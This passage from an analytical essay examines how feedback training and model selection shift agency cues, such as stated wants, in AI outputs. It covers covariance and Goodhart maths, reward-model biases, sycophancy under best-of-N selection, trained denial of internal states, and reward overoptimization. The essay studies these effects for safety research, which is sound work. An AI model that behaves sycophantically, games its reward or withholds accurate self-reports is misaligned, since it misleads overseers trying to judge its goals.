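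For a cue that is either present or absent, Cov(g, r) equals p(1 − p)·Δ, where p is the cue's frequency in the base model and Δ is the difference in average reward between responses with and without it. Suppose that 30% of base responses state a want, that they earn 0.5 more reward than the others, and that rewards don't vary within either group. At β = 1, the approximation gives a rise of 10.5 percentage points in the cue's frequency. In the exact calculation, the odds of the cue are multiplied by e^0.5, or about 1.65, so its frequency rises to about 41%. If responses with the cue earned 0.5 less, its frequency would fall to about 21%.

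Because of the factor p(1 − p), training changes a cue's frequency most when the cue appears in about half of the base model's responses. With the same advantage, a cue in 1% of responses would rise only to 1.6%. A cue that the base model never produces can't covary with reward, so in this idealized picture training can't introduce it.

A cue can have an advantage even if it has no effect on the reward model's score. Suppose the reward model gives one extra point for warmth and none for stated wants. If 70% of the responses with a stated want are warm, compared with 20% of the others, the average advantage is again 0.5, and at β = 1 the cue again rises to about 41%. If a developer deleted the stated wants from a sample of responses without changing their warmth, the scores would stay the same, and the developer might wrongly conclude that training would not change how often the cue appears.

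Developers can also apply pressure without retraining the model, by generating N responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. This is best-of-N selection. Jakesch and colleagues did something similar when they kept the profiles most likely to pass as human. If U is the share of base responses that score no higher than a given response, Shapira and colleagues show that, barring ties,

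change in the average of g = N·Cov(g, U^(N−1))

For N = 2 this is twice the covariance between the cue and the response's rank. If responses with the cue had an average rank of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for all responses, keeping the better of two would raise the share with the cue from 30% to 36%. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the rewards, not their size.

### Why the direction can reverse

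The covariance has to be recalculated as training changes how often the model gives each response. Shapira and colleagues prove that at any pressure β, the average of g changes at a rate equal to the covariance of g and r under the model as trained so far, π_β. At the start, this is the base model's covariance. Later, low-reward responses have become rare, so the covariance depends mostly on differences among high-reward responses.

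They construct an example in which stronger optimization pressure reverses the direction of selection. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 30% of base responses contain the cue, a stated want, and earn a reward of 1. Of the rest, 95% earn 0 and 5% earn 4. Responses without the cue earn only 0.2 on average, so weak pressure makes the cue more common, and its share rises to 35% at β = 0.5. But the weights e^(βr) grow fastest for the few responses that earn 4, so the cue's share falls to 24% at β = 1 and 2% at β = 2.

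In this example, the effect of best-of-N on the cue also reverses as N grows, with larger swings. With seven candidates, an excellent response is still unlikely and a response with the cue beats all the ordinary ones, so the cue appears in 72% of selected responses. With 64 candidates, there is usually an excellent response, and the cue appears in only 10%.

As training pressure increases, a cue can also become rarer at first and then more common. Suppose that all responses without the cue earn the same reward. Four in five uses of the cue win 65% of their comparisons with these responses, while one in five is badly out of place and wins only 5%. Raters then choose the response with the cue 53% of the time, but its average reward is 0.09 lower. This is because losing 95% of comparisons implies a much lower reward, so very weak pressure makes the cue slightly rarer. By β = 1, training has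 removed most of the bad uses, and a cue that started at 30% has risen to 39%. How often raters choose responses with a cue is therefore not enough to predict how training will change the cue's frequency.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the sign of the reward difference predicts whether sycophancy increases or decreases. They used factual questions to which a user had added a wrong belief, such as a guess at the answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Under best-of-N selection, sycophancy increased with N on those prompts and decreased on the others.

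This supports the predicted direction for sycophancy, but nobody seems to have run the same test on stated wants or persistence. The calculation for training also assumes a reward model trained on unlimited data and an algorithm that reaches the best possible trade-off, and real training achieves neither. The best-of-N formula requires no assumptions about training, so it is safer to apply to an untested cue.

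### Which way does the pressure run?

The largest body of evidence on direction comes from *HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025), which examines whether people prefer chatbots to sound human. Its measure, HumT, uses GPT-2 to compare how likely a text is after "He said" or "She said" with how likely it is after "It said". "Hello!" gets a positive score and a piece of computer code gets a negative one. High-scoring texts contain more first-person pronouns and warm language.

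HumT, a measure of how human-like a text is, was applied to more than 400,000 examples from preference and usage datasets. In all five preference datasets, the preferred responses were less human-like on average. The difference was largest, at 4%, in PRISM, a set of conversations with people from 75 countries, often on value-laden subjects. Greetings were an exception, with preferred responses 3% more human-like, but that difference was not statistically significant.

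Even a 4% difference can matter, because training can apply it many times over. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on 500 randomly chosen preference pairs, and its responses became less human-like. The preferences in ordinary training data were apparently enough to cause this change.

There are reasons for doubt. Many of the pairs came from two different models, but training depends on the covariance among a single model's responses. In several of the pairs the paper prints, a stronger model such as GPT-4 beats a weaker, chattier one, so raters may have chosen the plainer response because it was the better answer. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model to sound less human, annotators preferred its responses for 40% of prompts and the original model's for 36%, a difference that was not significant. Those who preferred the plainer model often found it less wordy, and some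 disliked an AI that pretended to have feelings. Others preferred the original because it was friendlier.

HumT also measures tone rather than goal-directedness. Stating a want uses the word "I" and would probably raise the score, but retrying after an error might not change it. HumT reads only the first 300 characters of a response, so it would miss most cues late in a long answer.

Other evidence suggests that feedback training increases agency cues. Cheng and colleagues found that the chatbot responses they examined were more human-like than ordinary web text, which they attribute to training after the base stage. But chatbots hold conversations, unlike most web pages, and the instruction examples may account for much of the difference before any rater is involved. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found slightly more joy and love in the responses that people chose, and slightly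 more anger in those they rejected. Feedback training may therefore make expressions of pleasant emotion more common.

Benchmarks can also favor human-like language in one part and penalize it in another. One part of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, covers casual chat, and the answers it counts as correct are significantly more human-like than the others. In a set of mathematics problems from the same benchmark, the word "I" occurs in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones. The people who built that set presumably didn't intend this pattern, but a reward model that learned from such data could penalize "I" everywhere, including in sentences that begin "I want".

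Some of the pressure against agency cues is deliberate. *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) compiles ways to make a system's output less human-like, drawn from 20 earlier papers and from 350 people who rewrote chatbot responses. These include removing "I", avoiding verbs such as "think" and "understand", and forbidding the system to claim preferences or feelings. A developer who gives raters such a rule, or builds it into the reward, puts the cue at a disadvantage whether or not users like it. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of 115 AI models, argues that such training teaches models to deny being conscious, so their self-reports depend more on reward than on any internal state.

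The pressure therefore probably differs between agency cues. Training may encourage "I'd love to help" and discourage "I want to go on existing", although both are stated wants. An average over all stated wants would hide the difference.

### Pressure that raters do not supply

The reward model can misrepresent what raters like. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and used a language model to rewrite an answer to each so that it had more of the feature. They then reversed the change with a second rewrite and used the result as the comparison, so that both versions carried the marks of rewriting. Three people and four reward models judged each pair.

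On average, the features correlated −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with a reward model's preferences. Training against such a reward model would make the features more common, even though people slightly dislike them.

The researchers traced part of the problem to the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can turn a weak tendency like this into a rule and apply it where people would not. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that the problem may also come from reward models favouring the style of the models that wrote or labelled their training data. If those models often say they would love to help, a reward model could learn to favour the phrase even if no rater liked it.

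None of the five features is purely an agency cue. Sycophancy comes closest, because the rewritten answers praise the user's question so effusively that they could seem enthusiastic. Reward models favoured the sycophantic answer about as often as people did, but general-purpose chatbots used as judges chose it 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. This difference matters when developers use such chatbots in place of human raters. It is still unknown whether reward models exaggerate people's liking for answers that state wants, but the same method of paired rewriting could test this.

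Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models. They found training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the original choice. Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, because the reward models had not overvalued these features and the correction went too far. A developer who applied the method to agency cues without first measuring what people prefer could easily end up selecting against cues that raters don't dislike.

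Shapira and colleagues derive a more exact correction, which subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every response that shows the feature:

λ = (1/β)·ln(m_1/m_0)

where m_1 and m_0 are the averages of e^(βr) among base responses with and without the feature. In the example with a constant advantage of 0.5, the penalty is exactly 0.5 and the cue stays at 30%. They set the penalty to zero when the formula gives a negative value, because they only want to prevent sycophancy from increasing. To keep an agency cue from becoming rarer, a developer would have to allow negative penalties, and so pay the model for showing the cue. Either version needs a reliable detector for the cue, and Shapira and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector risks exploiting its errors. They did not test the correction in training.

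### When training suppresses a cue

Making a cue rare can damage its ecological validity as much as making it common. Suppose that half of a population of systems are goal-directed. The goal-directed ones state a want in 80% of their responses and the others in 20%, and an observer reads one response from each system. Suppose also that every system then goes through the same training, which leaves its goals unchanged and either favours or penalizes stated wants by 0.5 at a pressure of β = 3.6. This multiplies or divides each system's odds of stating a want by about 6.

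| | Before training | Cue favoured | Cue penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed systems that state a want | 80% | 96% | 40% |
| Other systems that state a want | 20% | 60% | 4% |
| Correlation of cue and goal-directedness | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Chance that a system with the cue is goal-directed | 80% | 61% | 91% |
| Chance that a system without the cue is goal-directed | 20% | 9% | 39% |

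The correlation falls by the same amount in both cases. Pressure that multiplied or divided the odds by 100 would lower it to 0.13. If every system stated a want, or none did, the cue could not distinguish between systems.

When training favours the cue, the observer ascribes goals to too many of the systems that state a want. When training penalizes the cue instead, a stated want is rare but better evidence of goals than before, and she underestimates how many of the systems that don't state a want are goal-directed. She expects 20%, and the true figure is 39%. This may be the worse error for a safety researcher, who would be overlooking systems that have goals.

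*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study of how well language models detect and report their own internal states, provides some evidence that training models to deny having such states can make them worse at this task. The researchers fine-tuned models on about 1,000 pairs in which the preferred answer affirmed having internal states and the rejected answer gave a standard denial. This improved performance in four of five models. Similar pairs that affirmed only a functional analogue of such states improved it in all five. The researchers conclude that learned denial suppresses true detection. The study's criterion is an internal state rather than a goal, so the result doesn't give a validity for stated wants. But it suggests that a model trained to say nothing about itself may withhold accurate information as well as inaccurate information.

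### What training chooses between

Feedback training selects among responses that one system might give to one prompt, while ecological validity is about differences between systems. Similarly, picking the most enthusiastic of ten cover letters drafted by one applicant doesn't make that applicant any keener on the job, though an employer who picks the most enthusiastic letter from ten applicants may well end up with a keener employee.

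In the covariance formula, let G be the goal-directedness of the system that wrote a response. If all the candidate responses come from the same system and G doesn't vary among them, the covariance of G with e^(βr) is zero at every level of pressure. Training can then make stated wants much more common without selecting for goal-directedness, however strongly the two correlate across systems. Training also changes the system, so its goal-directedness may rise or fall as a side effect, but the correlation across systems gives no reason to expect it to rise with the cue.

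Much the same applies to differences between occasions. Suppose a system pursues its task more tenaciously on programming problems than in small talk, and also states more wants when it is programming. Across many conversations, stated wants would be a valid cue to this system's tenacity. But training compares responses to the same prompt, and two answers to the same programming problem may not differ in tenacity at all. Because these comparisons never set programming answers against small talk, they cannot reward the difference that makes the cue valid.

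Goal-directedness can vary among the candidates when a response includes actions. In a long task, a model might rebuild a fallen tower of blocks in one run and give up in another. If the runs where it writes "I want to finish this" are also the runs where it rebuilds, selecting for the sentence also selects for rebuilding. This overlap has to be measured within a single model and task, so the correlation between models that Everitt and colleagues found for persistence doesn't settle whether it exists.

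Developers can also reward outcomes directly. Lambert describes a newer kind of training that rewards results a computer can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. Where such tasks require a model to adjust its behaviour until it succeeds, this training may make it more goal-directed, whatever it writes about its wants. A developer who uses both this method and feedback training may change the cue in one stage and the property in another, and the two need not change together.

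Feedback can also select among whole systems. A company might train several versions of a model and release the one that users rate highest. These versions can differ in goal-directedness, so choosing the one with the most appealing stated wants could also mean choosing a more goal-directed one. The size of this effect depends on how strongly the appeal of stated wants correlates with goal-directedness across the versions, which can't be measured by comparing responses from a single version.

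## How much validity is lost when selection picks up noise?

If a company releases the version of its model that states its wants most appealingly, it is selecting on a cue that only partly reflects goal-directedness. The rest of the cue is noise, meaning anything that makes a system state more or fewer wants regardless of its goals, such as a chatty house style. The released version will probably be above average in both goal-directedness and noise. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect regressional Goodhart, and describe it as the most fundamental of their four because any inexact measure is subject to it.

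### The shrinkage formula

Let the cue be X = Y + Z, where Y is goal-directedness and Z is noise that is independent of Y. The regression line of Y on X has the slope Cov(X, Y)/Var(X). Because Z is independent of Y, the covariance is just Var(Y), while Var(X) is Var(Y) + Var(Z). If Y and Z are both normally distributed, the line also gives the exact average of Y at each value of the cue:

E[Y | X = x] = E[Y] + (x − E[X])·Var(Y)/(Var(Y) + Var(Z))

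If a system's cue is some amount above average, its expected goal-directedness is above average by only a fraction of that amount. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) apply the same formula to reward models and prove that it also holds approximately for noise that isn't normal, if the noise stays within narrow bounds.

The fraction of a cue's excess that comes from goal-directedness is, on average, the square of the cue's validity. With a validity of 0.6, goal-directedness accounts for 36% of the excess and noise for the other 64%. If each variable is measured in its own standard deviations, the slope of goal-directedness on the cue is 0.6 rather than 0.36, because the cue has a larger standard deviation than goal-directedness.

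### Selecting the top tenth

Suppose that stated wants have a validity of 0.6 across a large population of systems, and that only the tenth with the most stated wants reach the public. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the released systems average 1.75 on stated wants but only 0.6 × 1.75, or 1.05, on goal-directedness. Selecting directly for goal-directedness would have raised that second average to 1.75.

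The correlation within the released group depends on u, the ratio of the cue's standard deviation in that group to its original standard deviation. For the top tenth, u is 0.41. The slope is still r, so the part of goal-directedness that the cue predicts now has a standard deviation of ru. The errors around the line still have a variance of 1 − r². The total variance of goal-directedness in the group is therefore 1 − r² + r²u², and the correlation is the standard deviation of the predicted part divided by that of the whole:

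r′ = ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.6 and u = 0.41, this gives about 0.29.

Selecting on the cue doesn't change the slope, because it removes every system below the cutoff and none above it. The systems at each remaining cue value are the same as before, so their average goal-directedness is unchanged.

Selection also makes goal-directedness and noise negatively correlated, though they were independent in the full population. A released system with little goal-directedness must have had a lot of noise to be selected. *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings* (Hunter, Schmidt and Le, 2006) gives an example from personnel testing in which this correlation is −0.47. Among the released systems it is about −0.70.

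| Systems kept | Average cue | Average goal-directedness | u | Correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Top fifth | 1.40 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Top tenth | 1.75 | 1.05 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Top hundredth | 2.67 | 1.60 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

The formula also works reasonably well on real data. *Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, uses the scores of 668 people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two American college admissions tests. The scores correlated 0.66 overall and 0.43 among people with more than 1200 points on the SAT. With the chapter's value of 0.51 for u, the formula predicts 0.41 for the second group. The formula assumes a linear relation, an even spread of errors and selection on the cue alone. Gross and Fleischman state the same conditions for the standard correction in *Restriction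 of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*.

### What the observer gets wrong

An observer who knows the regression line makes no systematic error about the released systems. She sees a cue of 1.75, expects goal-directedness of 1.05, and is right on average. Her typical error for a single system is 0.8 standard deviations, the same as before selection.

An observer who takes the cue at face value expects 1.75 and overestimates the average released system by 0.70. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that people who take value estimates at face value and choose the option with the highest one should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is unbiased. Shrinking each estimate towards the average, as the formula does, corrects for this. A chatbot user can't easily do this because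 she would need to know the average for all systems and how noisy the cue is, and nobody tells her these things.

Selection makes comparisons between systems less reliable even for the well-informed observer. If she picks two systems at random from the full population, the one that states more wants is also the more goal-directed in about 70% of cases, compared with about 59% if she picks two at random from the released systems.

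### Selection on something other than the cue

Developers select on user approval, which depends on many things, more often than on stated wants alone. Suppose that approval correlates 0.5 with stated wants and carries no information about goal-directedness beyond what stated wants carry. If a company keeps the top tenth on approval, the slope of goal-directedness on stated wants is still 0.6, and the correlation between them falls only to 0.56. Noise in the cue reduces validity only slightly here because selecting on approval selects only weakly on the cue.

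The slope does change if selection is related to goal-directedness in some other way. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, illustrate this with simulated test scores and job performance that correlate 0.60. When they kept only the upper half on performance itself, the correlation fell to 0.412 and the regression line flattened, with a slope that should fall from 0.6 to about 0.28 in standard units. A company that released only the systems that pursued long tasks most tenaciously would likewise flatten the line that predicts goal-directedness from stated wants. An observer who used the old line would then underestimate the goal-directedness of the released systems, including those that say little about what they want.

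Selection can also mislead a researcher who studies only released systems. In another of Dunbar and Linn's examples, two predictors correlate 0.50 and 0.45 with the criterion. Among the top tenth on the stronger predictor, its correlation falls to 0.23 and the weaker predictor's falls to 0.31. A study of public chatbots could rank stated wants below a cue that is less valid across all systems, only because companies had selected on stated wants.

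The researcher could run the formula backwards to estimate the original correlation, but she would need to know how much the cue varied among all the candidates, including those the company never released, and what the company selected on. Hunter and colleagues estimate that earlier meta-analyses had understated the correlation between mental ability and job performance by about 25%, because they corrected for selection on the test itself when employers had mostly selected on other things.

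### Does this count as Goodhart's law?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online critique of the four-part classification, argues that regressional Goodhart isn't an example of Goodhart's law. People usually take the law to mean that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Height is an imperfect measure of basketball ability, but if seven-foot players are still better on average than players who are six foot three, height is no worse a measure at the top of the range than elsewhere. The critique suggests reserving the name for failures that go beyond the error already present in an imperfect correlation. It acknowledges that the correlation usually falls when the range narrows, but says this is probably not what the classification meant.

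Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart and others originally discussed. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, calls the regressional kind "by far the most benign" and names the adversarial kind as the main mechanism behind the original law. It also advises anyone who faces only regressional Goodhart to keep choosing the option with the highest proxy value, since that option is still the best in expectation.

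The shrinkage formula helps distinguish regressional Goodhart from worse problems. Under the formula, expected goal-directedness keeps rising with the cue however far selection goes, although noise with heavier tails than the normal distribution can break this pattern. Gao and colleagues tested the equivalent prediction for response quality, using a large reward model in place of human judgment and smaller ones as proxies. As they optimized against a proxy, the large model's score rose and then fell. They concluded that either the noise must violate the formula's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart was also occurring.

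The critique is right about an observer who wants to know how goal-directed one particular system is, because the cue means the same thing to her as it did before selection. It is less convincing for an observer who wants to tell the released systems apart, because the cue's ecological validity in that population, in Brunswik's correlational sense, has halved. Personnel psychologists usually treat such a drop as an artifact. *Correction of validity coefficients for direct restriction in range*, for example, says that validities computed only on the people selected do not reflect a test's actual utility. That makes sense for an employer, who uses the test to choose among all the applicants. But a chatbot user only encounters the released systems, so the lower correlation is the relevant one for her.

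### Choosing among systems and among responses

Regressional Goodhart can affect agency cues when developers or users choose among systems that differ in goal-directedness. This condition is at least plausible, because the eight models that Everitt and colleagues tested differed in how fully they pursued the goals they were given.

Such a choice raises goal-directedness more when the candidates differ more in it. Suppose again that validity is 0.6 across all systems on the market. If a company could choose among ten of these at random, the one with the most stated wants would on average be 0.92 standard deviations above the mean in goal-directedness. But ten versions of the company's own model share most of their training. If they vary only half as much in goal-directedness, with the same amount of noise, the validity among them is 0.35. The version with the most stated wants would then on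 average be only 0.27 of the market's standard deviations above the versions' mean. A validity estimated across different companies' models could therefore greatly overstate how much goal-directedness a company adds by choosing among its own versions.

In the extreme case, the candidates don't differ in the property at all. The web article *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from Smith and Winkler in which three options are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate has a standard error of 1, and the highest of the three averages 0.85, entirely because of noise. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper confirms that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.

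Feedback training is often close to this limit, since it chooses among responses from a single system. But training also changes that system, so that it states more wants than a system with its goals would typically have stated before. This makes it misleading to call feedback training an ordinary case of regressional Goodhart with a very noisy cue. In the ordinary case, such as a company choosing among systems, selection discards some systems and leaves the others unchanged, which is why the regression line still holds.

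Even an observer who discounted the cue correctly before training will then overestimate the system's goal-directedness. Suppose that all the noise in stated wants comes from variation among a system's responses, and that training makes the system always write the kind of response that would have been the best of three. Its stated wants rise by about 0.68 of the cue's standard deviation across systems. Using the old slope of 0.6, the observer estimates the system's goal-directedness to be 0.41 standard deviations higher than before training, although its goals have not changed.

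## What happens when a cue is pushed beyond its familiar range?

Training may lead a system to state more wants than any of the people or systems from which observers learned what a stated want means. The old regression line still gives an estimate for such a system, but no observations in that range support the estimate. Manheim and Garrabrant call this failure extremal Goodhart. When a proxy takes an extreme value, conditions may be very different from those in which people observed its relation to the goal. The regression line itself can then be wrong, unlike in regressional Goodhart, which leaves the line unchanged.

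They distinguish two subtypes. In model insufficiency, people rely on a simplified relation that is roughly accurate over ordinary values:

M = G(s) + G′(s)

Here M is the proxy, G is the goal, s is the state of the world, and G′ is the error that comes from simplifying. The error is small in the familiar range and grows outside it, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve that looks straight over the values she has seen. In a change of regime, a different relation holds beyond some boundary a:

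G = M + x if M ≤ a, and G = M + y if M > a

One example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. Someone could learn perfectly how its readings relate to damage on ordinary days and still misjudge a hurricane.

### Too much talk of plans

Suppose, as an invented example, that people mention their plans three times per thousand words on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and that a test scores how well they actually plan. Up to five mentions, each extra mention goes with one more point on the test, on average. Beyond five, the average score stops rising, because someone who already plans thoroughly can talk about it more without planning any better. Over the ordinary range, the correlation between mentions and scores is 0.6. Only about 2% of people exceed five mentions, so an observer will hardly notice that scores level off. She learns to expect a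 score of 2 plus the number of mentions, however many there are.

Feedback training produces systems that mention plans about 12 times per thousand words. Her regression line predicts a planning score of 14 for them, but their average score is 7, even if they follow the same curve as people. A system with 14 mentions also plans no better than one with 10, so the cue has no validity among these systems. Discounting the cue for noise doesn't help, because the regression line already does that.

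This is model insufficiency, and she could correct it by studying the few people who talk about their plans constantly. But if the systems talk about plans for reasons that have no counterpart in people, the regime has changed. Studying those people won't tell her how well the systems plan, so she has to test the systems themselves.

Training could also push a cue below its familiar range. If it penalizes talk of plans, it could produce systems that never mention a plan, and the score of 2 that her line predicts for them is also little more than a guess.

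### Ordinary values in unusual combinations

A system can leave the familiar range without an extreme value on any single cue. Suppose how often people talk about their plans and how often they talk about changing them are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.8. A system is 1.5 standard deviations above the human average on the first cue and 1.5 below it on the second. About one person in 15 is at least that high on the first, and about one in 15 is at least that low on the second. But by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the correlation, only about one person in 77,000 is at least as far from the average on the two cues together.

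An observer may see a system talk a lot about its plans and very little about changing them. If she gives both cues equal weight, they will cancel out and she will judge the system to be average. Yet she has almost certainly never met a person who combines the two this way. The combination might indicate unusual resolve, or text that has nothing to do with what the system will do next. She would not discover the problem by checking each cue separately against the human range. Manheim and Garrabrant work only with a single measure, though they remark that several measures behave similarly.

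### When the noise has a heavy tail

A cue can also fail at the top of its range because of the kind of noise it contains. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. They keep only the cases with the highest M and examine what happens as that share shrinks. Further optimization becomes useless for the goal under a weak Goodhart's law and harmful to it under a strong one. If the goal and the discrepancy are independent, the outcome depends on their tails, meaning how quickly very large values become rare.

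If only systems with a cue of at least 4 reach the public, a system with a goal-directedness of 0 needs noise of at least 4, and one with a goal-directedness of 1 needs at least 3. If the noise follows an exponential distribution, noise that passes a threshold exceeds it by the same average amount however high the threshold is. Released systems of both kinds therefore have the same average cue, so the cue no longer distinguishes them, which is the weak law. With normal noise, the average excess shrinks as the threshold rises, so the correlation between the cue and goal-directedness stays positive and falls only slowly.

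Under a power law, very large values are much more common, and the higher the bar, the more the values that clear it exceed it on average. With the power law that El-Mhamdi and Hoang use in their figures, the average cue among released systems is 6.7 for those with no goal-directedness and 6.0 for those that are fully goal-directed, so a higher cue now indicates less goal-directedness in this group. The table applies the same power law to systems whose goal-directedness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an initial validity of 0.6.

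| Lowest cue kept | Share of systems kept | Average goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|
| No cutoff | 100% | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 41% | 0.76 |
| 1.26 | 16% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.15% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.52 |

Raising the cutoff at first makes selection better at picking out goal-directed systems, then makes it worse. At a cutoff of 4, a fully goal-directed system is still twice as likely to pass as one with no goal-directedness, but at a cutoff of 10 it is only 1.3 times as likely. Nearly every system that passes does so because of a very large amount of noise, which can occur whether or not the system is goal-directed.

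Heavy-tailed noise is regressional Goodhart by definition, because selection doesn't change the relation between cue and property, but its effect is more like that of extremal Goodhart. In the table's population, expected goal-directedness rises with the cue, levels off and then falls, so an observer who learned a straight line from ordinary systems will overestimate goal-directedness at the highest cue values. She could correct this error with enough data from the original population, but such data wouldn't be enough after a change of regime.

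The goal's tail also matters. When both tails follow power laws, the correlation among the top cases approaches 1 if the goal's tail is heavier and turns negative if the discrepancy's is heavier. It may turn negative only under extreme selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, where the discrepancy is small, this happens only among about the top one in four million cases.

The tail results have limited relevance to agency cues because they require a choice among many candidates that differ in goal-directedness. A company that releases one version in ten stays close to the peak in the table. Feedback training chooses among far more responses, but they all come from one system. A cue can leave its familiar range without a search across many systems, since training can move a single system to 12 mentions of plans per thousand words.

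### When the noise depends on the goal

The noise in an agency cue may well depend on how goal-directed a system is. A system without stable goals might state wants erratically, sometimes not at all and sometimes in every sentence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case with this kind of dependence, in which selecting on a measure makes the true goal worse without limit, even though the discrepancy between the two averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. Only the tail of the discrepancy changes, and it is heaviest where the goal is lowest.

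Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two other forms of dependence. In the first, the goal and the discrepancy are jointly normal, and the goal has the larger variance. The correlation between measure and goal then falls to zero among the top cases while the goal keeps rising, which they call benign. The covariance between goal and discrepancy affects only how fast the goal rises. If the goal has a variance of 1, the discrepancy has a variance of 0.5, and their covariance is zero, the goal eventually rises by 0.67 for each unit the cutoff rises. A covariance of 0.3 lowers this to 0.62, and one of −0.3 raises it to 0.78.

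In their second case, the discrepancy is heavy-tailed, and large discrepancies occur mostly where the goal is small. Selection then drives the goal to its minimum. Surprisingly, this happens faster when the discrepancy's tail is lighter, because a discrepancy of a given size then requires an even smaller goal. This is a single constructed example, but it shows that predicting the effect of selection requires knowing how the discrepancy depends on the goal, as well as how heavy its tail is.

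The benign result also requires more than light tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a light-tailed example in which only cases within one standard deviation of the average have any noise. The highest scores then come almost entirely from these middling cases, so selecting the highest scores cannot find the best cases.

The two papers on weak and strong laws also define "weak" and "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang would call the case in the table strong because the correlation turns negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi classify it as weak because the goal returns to its average, and they reserve "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its minimum.

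In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use both papers to argue for limiting how far developers optimize general-purpose AI. Developers can't express what they want mathematically, so they can't know the tail of the discrepancy between that goal and its proxy, or locate the point where optimization becomes harmful. Since the discrepancy can grow in any direction the proxy leaves open, Maier and colleagues consider the strong law a "plausible default." Their case for caution is more convincing than their case for the strong law, because not knowing the tail isn't evidence that it is heavy, and the theorems cover only particular distributions. Agency cues are a somewhat easier case than human values, because researchers can at least partly measure goal-directedness through behaviour.

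### Does a penalty for drifting help?

Developers penalize KL divergence from the base model partly to keep training where the reward model is reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty cannot guarantee good results if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A model can then get arbitrarily high reward while barely diverging from the base model and being no more useful than it.

A trained model can raise its average reward while diverging little from the base model by very rarely giving wildly overrated responses. Suppose a base model's response has a 1/t³ chance of earning a reward above t. If training raises the share of responses earning more than 1,000 from one in a billion to 0.5%, the average reward rises by at least 5, with a divergence of only about 0.07. Even rarer and more overrated responses could produce the same increase with less divergence. If rewards instead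 followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 5 would require a divergence of at least 12.5.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the penalty works, in that loosening it improves responses without limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the rewards looked roughly normally distributed, except in one ambiguous test on random text. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are independent of quality. They think dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall under heavy optimization.

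*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different penalty, the Rényi divergence, which grows more when a rare response becomes much more likely. The paper proves that this penalty limits how far the reward can rise for a class of heavy-tailed rewards. In its experiments, response quality, as scored by a stronger reward model, collapsed under the KL penalty but not under the Rényi penalty. However, the researchers had to create the heavy tails by raising rewards to powers of up to 10, because ordinary reward models seem to lack them.

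Neither penalty is designed specifically to keep an agency cue within the human range. Raising the share of responses that state a want from 30% to 90% requires a KL divergence of only about 0.8 per response. A developer could therefore triple the frequency of the cue while keeping the model fairly close to its base model by this measure.

### Have agency cues left the familiar range?

One way to find out is to compare how often cues occur in trained systems and in human text. Some training data is already far outside the human range. According to *Who Put the I in AI?*, the phrase "As an AI language model" occurs 0.21 times per billion tokens in a large collection of web text and 2,025 times per billion in a set of instruction examples, which is almost 10,000 times as often. However, the phrase is a self-description rather than a stated want, and a model doesn't necessarily reproduce the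 frequencies in its training data.

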